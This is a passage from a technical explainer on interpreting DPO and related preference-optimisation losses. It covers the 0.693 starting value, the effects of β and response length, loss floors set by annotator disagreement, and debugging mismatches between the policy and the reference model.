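# Interpreting training loss in preference optimisation methods such as DPO

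## Two stages of training and the loss each one reports

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Both stages work by lowering a loss, a number that the training software computes for each batch of examples and records during the run.

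The SFT and DPO losses look alike in a training log but measure different things. The SFT loss concerns the individual words of a single response, while the DPO loss compares one response with another and starts at 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) however good or bad the model is. Suppose that SFT ended at a loss of about 1.2, and that preference training on the same model then began at 0.69 and fell to 0.3. Someone who reads the log as one continuous curve will conclude that the model has improved fourfold. Someone who starts from 0.69 will see that the loss has a little more than halved, and might call the improvement slight. Neither conclusion is justified by these losses, and the model may even give worse answers than it did before preference training.

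### Supervised fine-tuning and token-level cross-entropy

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To predict a token, the model outputs a probability distribution over that vocabulary (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

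In SFT the developer supplies prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. The loss is the token-level cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example response, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi$ is the policy. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats per token. *WildTrace* (2026) notes that developers typically compute the loss only on the response tokens, with the prompt serving as context.

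Some papers write the formula without dividing by $T$. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, defines the loss as the negative log-probability of the entire response. A 200-token response with an average loss of 1.2 nats per token has a total log-probability of −240 nats. SFT training logs normally show the average, whereas standard DPO uses the totals.

A loss of 1.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 30% ($e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$), taking the geometric mean over all positions. A model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 128{,}000$, or about 11.8 nats. Pre-training, the long first phase on general text, closes most of the gap between these two losses. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) records a cross-entropy that dropped sharply early in pre-training and then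 declined slowly, to roughly 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens.

The loss does not fall to zero because that would require the model to give every correct token a probability of 100%, and in varied text the same beginning can continue in several ways. Suppose the prompt "Name a primary colour" appears many times in a dataset, with "red", "yellow" and "blue" as equally frequent answers, each a single token. The best possible model gives each answer a probability of one third, and its average loss on that token is $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats. A model that put 98% on "red" and 1% on each of the others would have a very low loss on a third of the examples but a very high loss on the rest, averaging about 3.08 nats. The minimum of 1.10 is the entropy of the answers, and no amount of training on such data can bring the average below it.

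Real responses mix open choices of this kind with tokens that the context almost determines, such as the second half of a long word, so their minimum loss is an average over both. This minimum is higher for open-ended tasks. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) observes that a single reference response is rarely the only best one for a writing task, and the model's developers use preference training on writing tasks partly for that reason.

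Training loss can fall below this limit if the model memorises the responses, which is undesirable. This can happen when each prompt occurs with only one response and the model sees the dataset several times. The loss on the training data can then fall well below what the model would achieve on new text. If cross-entropy fell from 1.2 to 0.3, the typical probability of the correct token would have risen from 30% to 74%. On varied prose, most practitioners would suspect memorisation, although a DPO loss of 0.3 would not suggest it.

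### Preference pairs and the people or models that label them

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

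The data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one labelled "preferred" and the other "dispreferred". In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. But according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic, with a strong AI model rating the outputs of other models.

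Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a Swiss collaboration led by ETH Zürich and EPFL, is a recent example with full documentation. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to models with 8 and 70 billion parameters after SFT and a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. To build a fixed dataset for the larger model, they collected responses from 24 models of very different sizes. An AI judge then scored each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average score became the preferred one and the lowest the dispreferred one, which gave 245,898 pairs. Both models were also trained on pairs made during the run. The current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and a smaller judge scored them for helpfulness alone.

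Some recipes don't use a judge. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one used to train the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. The developers relied on the larger model being better overall and didn't compare the two responses, so in some pairs the "preferred" response may well be the worse one.

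A response can be labelled "preferred" because a person chose it, a judge scored it higher, or a larger model wrote it. In each case, the preference loss uses the same formula and measures agreement with the labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn labels into a loss, DPO needs an assumption about how preferences arise. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt has a reward score $r$, and that the chance of one response being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores:

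$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of $r_1-r_2$. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the first wins with a probability of about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%. The model also allows for disagreement. With a difference of 1, roughly 27 labels in 100 will favour the lower-scoring response, even without clerical mistakes.

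The same formula underlies Elo ratings, which began in chess and are now used to rank language models. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that DPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model by 176 Elo points over its SFT version. That corresponds to a win probability of 73.3%, or a difference of about 1 on the scale used above.

The reward scores are unobserved values that we assume in order to explain the labels, and this explanation can fail. For example, no set of scores fits judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

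### The reference policy and KL divergence

Preference training also needs a fixed model for comparison, so the developer freezes a copy of the model before training starts. This copy is the reference policy, and training changes only the other copy, the policy. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when it is available. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that. The policy and the reference policy are usually identical at the first step of training.

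The log-ratio measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy for a single response. It is the log-probability of the whole response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. A positive value means the response has become more likely since the start of preference training.

KL divergence extends the comparison from one response to the whole distribution by averaging the log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After training, the policy gives one 90% and the other 10%. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61 nats, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies agree exactly.

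Reinforcement learning from human feedback subtracts β (beta) times this divergence from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from those responses can earn high scores for poor text. Second, without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. DPO keeps the same aim and the same β. However, a DPO run on a fixed dataset generates no responses, so its log does not normally show how large the divergence has become.

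### Four parts of alignment quality

Whether the model in the opening example has improved depends on what "improved" means. Alignment quality here means how well a model's own responses match what its developers and users wanted. It has at least four parts, which need different tests.

- **Judged preference on new prompts.** People or AI judges compare the model's responses with those of another model, on prompts that were not in the training data. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model wins.
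- **Safety.** The model should decline harmful requests without also declining harmless ones.
- **Reliability on unfamiliar prompts.** Good behaviour should carry over to kinds of prompt, or ways of using the model, that the preference pairs did not cover.
- **Retained abilities.** The model should still be able to do the mathematics, programming or translation that it could do before.

Xu and colleagues' tests of Apertus 1.5 touched on all of these. The table shows the percentage-point change in benchmark scores from before preference training to after it.

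| What they tested | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +8.7 | +25.9 |
| Safety | +3.9 | +5.4 |
| Average in "thinking" mode | +4.2 | +6.6 |
| Knowledge | +13.0 | +2.3 |
| Mathematics | +4.1 | +4.8 |

In thinking mode the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. None of the preference training used this mode, so the third row is some evidence of reliability beyond the training conditions. The share of degenerate outputs also fell, from 1.7% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger one. Every result in the table improved, but by very different amounts, and a gain in chat would have poorly predicted the gain in knowledge.

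In other cases the parts conflict. Mahadik and colleagues tried many DPO settings on their 4-billion-parameter model. The learning rate (the size of each training step) that scored best with chat judges was one fifth of the rate that scored best on tests with fixed answers. In safety training, when the Index SLM developers used human-written refusals as the preferred responses, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. Refusals that the model had written itself did not have these side effects.

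Abilities can decline even when developers don't intend to trade them for something else. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a Portuguese model whose developers added more Portuguese preference data after some of its Portuguese-specific skills weakened. The Instella-MoE case is closer to the puzzle in the log, because DPO converged in a first attempt but the model scored lower on benchmarks than it had after SFT. Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the sub-networks, which they had tuned for much higher learning rates. With this mechanism on, 54% of tokens went to a different leading sub-network than after SFT. Switching it off reduced that share to 5%, and DPO then improved the responses while preserving the model's reasoning.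 The same recipe had caused no such loss in a model without experts.

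## What a DPO loss value measures and why it differs from cross-entropy

The DPO loss for one preference pair depends on the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses under both the policy and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the RLHF objective. The derivation explains the roles of β and the reference policy, and why the loss contains so little information about either response alone.

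### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, both terms are averages over responses sampled from $\pi$ and combine into one. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

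$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{v(x,y)}\right]$$

Here $v(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference probability of a response multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If these reweighted values added up to 1 over all responses, the whole expression would be a KL divergence. They generally don't, so the next step, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, sets out line by line, is to divide them by their sum:

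$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}v(x,y), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{v(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The objective is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \ln Z(x)$. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is lowest when the KL term is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by reward.

Suppose again that a prompt has two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, and that their rewards are 1.1 and 0. If β is 0.5, the reweighted values are $0.5 \times e^{1.1/0.5} = 4.51$ and $0.5 \times e^{0} = 0.5$. Dividing each by their sum, 5.01, gives the best policy's probabilities of 90% and 10%. If β were 1, the same rewards would give 75% and 25%, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

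No one can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the sum covers all of them. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

The first term on the right, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. In the two-response example, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, so the implicit rewards are 0.29 and −0.81. Adding $\beta\ln Z$, which is 0.81, to each recovers the original rewards of 1.1 and 0.

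The term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. In the example, 0.29 minus −0.81 gives 1.1, which is the correct difference even though both implicit rewards are too low by 0.81. The resulting preference probability depends only on the log-ratios and β.

Finally, DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the dispreferred one and σ for the logistic function. The reward margin $m$ and the loss for the pair are:

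$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma(m) = \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

The training log shows the average of this loss over many pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing rewards as log-ratios does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, an implicit reward can match any reward function except for an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. But because it can vary between prompts, implicit rewards have no common zero, and implicit rewards of 0.29 on one prompt and 0.5 on another would not show which response was better.

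The proof that $\pi^*$ is optimal assumes the policy can take any distribution, separately for each prompt. In practice, a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and a dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Lowering the loss on the available pairs is therefore a much weaker result than reaching $\pi^*$.

### A cross-entropy with one binary label per pair

The DPO loss is a binary cross-entropy, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it. Like the SFT loss, it is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, but the answer in DPO is which of two responses is preferred, rather than the next token in a text.

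| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The next token of the example response | The label recording which response won |
| Possible answers | The whole vocabulary, often over 100,000 tokens | Two |
| Unit | Nats per token | Nats per comparison |
| Loss with even guessing | 11.8 (for 128,000 tokens) | 0.693 |
| Meaning of a loss of 0.3 | A typical probability of 74% for the correct token | A typical probability of 74% for the recorded label |

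Both columns show 74% because $e^{-0.3}$ is about 0.74 whatever the probability refers to. In the log from the opening example, the fall in loss from 0.69 to 0.3 means that the typical probability of the recorded label rose from 50% to 74%. It does not mean the model has become better at predicting text.

The policy and the reference policy each process the two responses separately, rather than seeing both together and choosing between them. The DPO formula then combines the four resulting log-probabilities into one probability. DPO therefore scores one prediction per pair, even when each response has 200 tokens, whereas SFT scores 200 predictions for a single response of that length.

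Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's training software, includes a sample log with values on both scales. At step 50, about 8% of the way through the run, the DPO loss is 0.684 and the negative log-likelihood on test data is 1.87.

The implicit rewards in the same log explain the loss of 0.684. They average 0.054 for preferred responses and 0.032 for dispreferred ones, a difference of about 0.021. If every pair had exactly that margin, the loss would be 0.682. The reported value is slightly higher because margins vary and the loss curve is convex, so a pair with a below-average margin adds more to the loss than a pair equally far above average subtracts. This asymmetry also matters when diagnosing a run whose loss starts at the wrong value.

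### Why the loss starts at 0.693

When the policy and the reference policy are the same model, every log-ratio is zero, so every margin is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. β doesn't affect this value because it multiplies zero, and neither do the lengths of the responses, the difficulty of the prompts or the quality of the model.

Common software sets up this starting point automatically. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source implementation, specifies that the reference is the policy before DPO unless the user supplies another. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* also describes the trained model as starting from a copy of the reference.

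The first loss in a log can be slightly lower than 0.693 because Hugging Face's software reports an average over ten training steps by default, and the policy has begun to change by the end of them. A larger discrepancy may be harmless if the software adds another loss to the preference loss. One of NVIDIA's example commands includes an SFT loss with a weight of 0.1. If the SFT cross-entropy were 1.2 and the preference loss had a weight of 1, the total would start at 0.693 + 0.12, or 0.813.

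Without such an addition, an initial loss clearly different from 0.693 means that the policy and reference models assign different probabilities to the same responses before any training update. This can have several causes.

**Dropout.** Dropout randomly switches off part of a network's internal activity during training, so two copies of a model with identical weights produce different log-probabilities. Hugging Face disables dropout in both models by default. AReaL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the guide to another open-source library, says this setting is required for stability and makes the log-probabilities deterministic. Suppose dropout shifted the difference between the two log-ratios by 5 nats in a typical pair, upwards as often as downwards. With β at 0.1, the margins would typically be 0.5 above or below zero, and the average loss would start at about 0.72. This noise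 raises the starting loss because of the convexity described above.

Low numerical precision can distort the DPO loss. Many training runs use the 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048 it can represent only multiples of 8, so a total log-probability of −1,203 becomes −1,200. If the software rounded the reference's total but kept the policy's in 32-bit precision, the log-ratio would be −3 instead of 0, which would shift the margin by 0.3 at a β of 0.1. For a 100-token response, the error would be at most about half a nat and hard to notice.

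verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a troubleshooting page for a reinforcement learning library, recommends a similar check, verifying that a ratio averages about 1.0 at step 1, along with keeping certain intermediate values in 32-bit precision. A probability ratio of 1 is a log-ratio of 0, so checking for a DPO loss of 0.693 at step 1 is much the same check.

Suppose the user loads the SFT model as the policy but mistakenly loads the original pre-trained model as the reference. SFT has probably made both responses more likely, say by 30 nats for the preferred one and 22 for the dispreferred one. At a β of 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371 before the first update. The run looks promising, but the gain came from SFT.

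A similar mistake is possible with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner library, the policy under LoRA is the reference model plus these added weights. If a user resumes from added weights trained in an earlier run, and the reference is the model without them, the policy and the reference differ from the first step.

A chat template inserts the markers that chat models need around each turn of a conversation. A different template changes the context of every token and so its probability. The policy and the reference normally receive the same text, but Hugging Face also lets users compute the reference log-probabilities in advance and store them. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory. If the user changes the template after storing these values, the two models will have scored different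 texts.

An initial loss of exactly 0.693 rules out only a mismatch between the policy and the reference model. The loss still starts at 0.693 if both models use the same wrong template or if all the preference labels are swapped. With swapped labels, the loss may then fall smoothly while the policy learns to prefer the worse responses.

The baseline can also change during a run. Hugging Face offers an option, off by default, that periodically moves the reference towards the current policy. With the suggested settings, every 512 steps it replaces the reference's weights with a mix of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. This shrinks the log-ratios, so the loss usually jumps back towards 0.693 even though the policy has not changed.

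### Three policies with the same loss

In this example, the preferred and dispreferred responses are each 100 tokens long, and β is 0.1. The reference model assigns a total log-probability of −120 nats to the preferred response and −130 nats to the dispreferred one. The table compares the reference model with three policies that training might produce.

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Reward margin | DPO loss | Cross-entropy on the preferred response |
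|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −120 | −130 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.20 |
| Policy A | −115 | −145 | 2 | 0.127 | 1.15 |
| Policy B | −125 | −155 | 2 | 0.127 | 1.25 |
| Policy C | −180 | −210 | 2 | 0.127 | 1.80 |

For policy A, the log-ratios are +5 and −15. Multiplying by 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.5 and −1.5, so the margin is 2. The logistic function of 2 is 0.881, so the loss is −ln 0.881, or 0.127. Policy B has log-ratios of −5 and −25, and policy C has −60 and −80. Both pairs also differ by 20 nats, so the loss is the same.

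The policies differ in cross-entropy. Policy A has become slightly better at predicting the preferred response and policy B slightly worse. Policy C's DPO loss is as good as policy A's, but its typical probability for each correct token has dropped from 30% to 17%, which makes the whole response about $10^{26}$ times less likely than under the reference. A developer who saw an SFT loss rise from 1.20 to 1.80 would stop the run and look for a bug.

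Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine how likely either response should be. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this property likelihood underdetermination. Subtracting 10 nats from both of policy A's values gives policy B, and subtracting 65 gives policy C. The probability taken from the two responses has to go to responses outside the pair, so policy C could be writing something better than the preferred response or something much worse.

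Cross-entropy on the preferred response measures how well the policy predicts one particular text. A policy can answer well in different words, so cross-entropy does not show whether its answers are good either. But a rise in cross-entropy as large as policy C's is a reason to read some of the policy's own responses, and the DPO loss would not have shown that rise.

### How β changes the value

The same three policies get very different losses if β changes, even though none of their log-probabilities do.

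| β | Reward margin of A, B and C | DPO loss | Log-ratio difference needed for a loss of 0.127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 200 nats |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.127 | 20 nats |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 4 nats |

With β at 0.01 the policies seem to have barely started training, and with β at 0.5 they seem to have finished. Differences of this size occur in practice. AReaL gives 0.05 to 0.5 as the typical range for β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks but 0.5 for summarising forum posts, so their summarisation and dialogue losses are not on the same scale.

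In the table, a larger β gives the same policy a lower loss. It also holds the policy closer to the reference during training, because the policy reaches any given loss after a smaller movement. As the last column shows, a policy trained with β at 0.5 has a loss of 0.127 when the log-ratios differ by 4 nats. With β at 0.01, they must differ by 200 nats to give the same loss, and training continues to push the policy until they do or until the run ends. Lambert warns in his lecture that a policy with a small β is free to over-optimise for this reason.

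A developer who tries several values of β therefore cannot choose between the runs by their final losses, because the run with the largest β could easily have both the lowest loss and the policy that has learned least.

### How response length changes the value

Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens, so small changes per token accumulate. In policy A, the average token of the preferred response gained 0.05 nats, making it about 5% more likely, and the average token of the dispreferred response lost 0.15 nats, making it about 14% less likely. Few readers would notice such changes in the generated text, but over 100 tokens they make the preferred response about 150 times more likely and the dispreferred one about 3 million times less likely.

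Suppose training raises every token of the preferred response by only 0.01 nats and lowers every token of the dispreferred one by the same amount, a change of about 1% in each probability. With β at 0.1, the loss depends on the length of the responses:

| Tokens in each response | Difference between log-ratios | Reward margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 nats | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 500 | 10 nats | 1 | 0.313 |
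| 1,000 | 20 nats | 2 | 0.127 |
| 2,000 | 40 nats | 4 | 0.018 |

A dataset of long essays can therefore reach a much lower loss than a dataset of short answers after the same change per token. By default, Hugging Face truncates each sequence to 1,024 tokens, so any later text contributes nothing to the margin.

Unequal response lengths can change the loss even when the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02 nats. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the dispreferred one has 200, their log-ratios are −8 and −4. At a β of 0.1, the margin is −0.4 and the loss rises to 0.913. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is +0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513.

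Some software can average the log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them. NVIDIA provides a setting for this, and Hugging Face offers a length-normalised version of the loss. With averaging, policy A's log-ratios become +0.05 and −0.15, so at a β of 0.1 the margin is 0.02 and the loss is 0.683, compared with 0.127 under the standard formula. The averaged version normally needs a much larger β, and its losses are not comparable with those of standard DPO. Other preference objectives also change the scale of the loss.

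### The floor set by disagreement

The lower limit of the DPO loss depends on how far annotators agree. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, and that the policy's log-ratios imply a probability $p$ for that preference. The expected loss on the label of a randomly chosen annotator is:

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

With 70% agreement, the average loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.7, where it equals 0.611. A higher $p$ reduces the loss on the majority's labels but increases the loss on the minority's by more. With 90% agreement, the minimum is 0.325. The loss can approach zero only when agreement is unanimous, and even then no finite margin reaches it. As with the minimum of 1.10 nats for the three primary colours in SFT, the minimum is above zero because the data contain more than one answer to the same question.

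Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out what a perfectly trained policy would look like. If a share α of annotators prefers $y_w$, then:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives an ideal reward margin of $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is 0.85 at 70% agreement and 2.20 at 90%. The three policies in the earlier example have a margin of 2, which implies an 88% probability that the preferred response is chosen. If 90% of annotators choose it, the policies are close to ideal, with an expected loss of 0.327. If only 70% do, the expected loss is 0.727, higher than the initial 0.693. The loss recorded on a majority label would be 0.127 in either case.

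A real dataset mixes easy and contested pairs, and its loss floor is the average of the floors for each pair. If half the pairs had 70% agreement and half had 90%, no policy could achieve an expected loss below 0.468 on labels from new annotators. A *training* loss of 0.3 on this dataset would be a sign that the policy had fitted peculiarities of its training labels that don't generalise to other annotators.

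Training loss can fall below the floor because most datasets contain each pair only once. Chen and colleagues noted that nearly all preference datasets of the time either used a single rater or published only the combined verdict of several raters. With one label, the recorded agreement on a pair is always 100%, and the loss on it can approach zero. They warned against mistaking that agreement for a unanimous preference.

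If 70% of annotators agree on each of 1,000 different pairs and each pair has one label, about 700 labels will match the majority preference and 300 the minority. A policy that gave each majority preference a probability of 70% would have a training loss of 0.611. A large model can get a lower training loss by memorising all 1,000 labels, including the 300 minority ones. If it reached a margin of 3 in favour of every recorded label, its training loss would be 0.049. If a second group of annotators then labelled the same pairs, they would agree with the recorded label 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the model's expected loss on their labels would be 1.31, nearly twice the starting value of 0.693.

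If the same dataset instead contained ten labels for each pair, seven favouring one response and three the other, memorisation could not bring the training loss below 0.611, because the training data would include the contradictory labels.

The floor also depends on who or what produced the labels. If 70% of the population prefers response 1 and five annotators vote on the pair, the majority will favour response 1 about 84% of the time. The minimum expected loss is then 0.445, compared with 0.611 for single votes, although people disagree as much as before. If an AI judge always gives the same label to the same pair, the floor can be zero even on questions that would divide people. In the Olmo 3 recipe, where the larger model always wrote the preferred response, the floor depends on how easily the two models' text can be told apart. A very low loss could then mean only that the policy has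 learned to favour the larger model's style.

### Why the training signal fades

The gradient of the loss shows what each pair contributes to an update. The derivative of −ln σ(m) with respect to the margin is −σ(−m), and the reference policy drops out because its parameters are frozen. This leaves:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

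Training moves the parameters against the gradient. The expression in brackets is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The weight σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong label under the current margin. It equals $1-e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss on the pair.

| Reward margin | DPO loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
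| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair that the policy gets badly wrong has a weight close to 1, while a pair with a margin of 4 has less than 4% of its original weight. The policy therefore learns mostly from the pairs it still gets wrong. This is useful when the labels are right, and Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model produce degenerate text. But if a dataset has contested or mistaken labels, many of the pairs with those labels will be among the most heavily weighted late in training.

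The weight depends only on the margin. As Guo and colleagues point out, it approaches zero once the margin is large enough, however improbable both responses have become. Policies A, B and C all have a weight of 0.119, even though policy C has been damaged more. As policy C's margin grows, the pressure to restore the preferred response's probability weakens, which partly explains likelihood displacement.

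When the weights of all pairs shrink together, the update can shrink proportionally less because the optimiser partly compensates. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, and Hugging Face's default is AdamW, both of which divide the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The effect of the weights is clearest within a batch, where pairs with small margins influence the update far more than pairs with large ones.

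A loss curve can therefore flatten for different reasons. In the dataset with ten labels per pair, it flattens at 0.611 because the effects of opposing labels cancel. At the ideal margin of 0.85, the seven majority labels each have a weight of 0.3 and the three minority labels each have a weight of 0.7, so the two groups balance exactly. With one label per pair, the curve flattens near zero because the weights have become tiny, even though a larger margin would still lower the loss. A curve can also flatten at any height because the learning rate is approaching zero. Hugging Face's default schedule reduces the rate steadily to zero by the end of the run.

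## Starting values and lower limits of other preference losses

Hugging Face's trainer offers 15 types of preference loss and logs whichever one the user picks as "loss", but the meaning of a value depends on the type. Under DPO, a loss of 0.4 means a typical probability of 67% for the recorded label. Under KTO, the same value means the loss has fallen only a fifth of the way from its start to zero. Under IPO with β at 0.1, it means the policy is very close to its target, and under ORPO, the model has probably memorised its training data.

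### Formulas, starting values and limits

In the table below, Δ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, in nats, and $m = \beta\Delta$ is the reward margin. For methods that use them, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Numerical values assume a β of 0.1, except for SimPO, which needs a larger β.

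| Method | Loss | Value when policy equals reference | Lower limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\ln\sigma(m)$ | 0.693 | 0, never reached | Nats per comparison |
| IPO, 2023 version | $(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | $\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$ = 25 | 0, at Δ = 5 | Squared nats |
| IPO, 2024 version | $\beta(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | $\frac{1}{4\beta}$ = 2.5 | 0, at Δ = 5 | Squared nats times β |
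| IPO, rescaled | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0, at Δ = 10 | Squared reward margin |
| SLiC hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 0, at Δ = 10 or more | Reward margin |
| DPO with label smoothing ε | $-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m)$ | 0.693 | 0.325 for ε = 0.1 | Nats per comparison |
| Robust DPO | $\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.693 | None | Nats per comparison |
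| KTO, unit weights | $1-\sigma(\pm\beta(r-z_0))$ | 0.5 | 0, never reached | A number from 0 to 1 per response |
| SimPO | $-\ln\sigma(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma)$ | Depends on the model | 0, never reached | Nats per comparison |
| ORPO | $-a_w+\lambda L_{\text{OR}}$ | Depends on the model | The minimum cross-entropy of the preferred responses | Nats per token, plus λ times nats per comparison |

### IPO and the SLiC hinge loss

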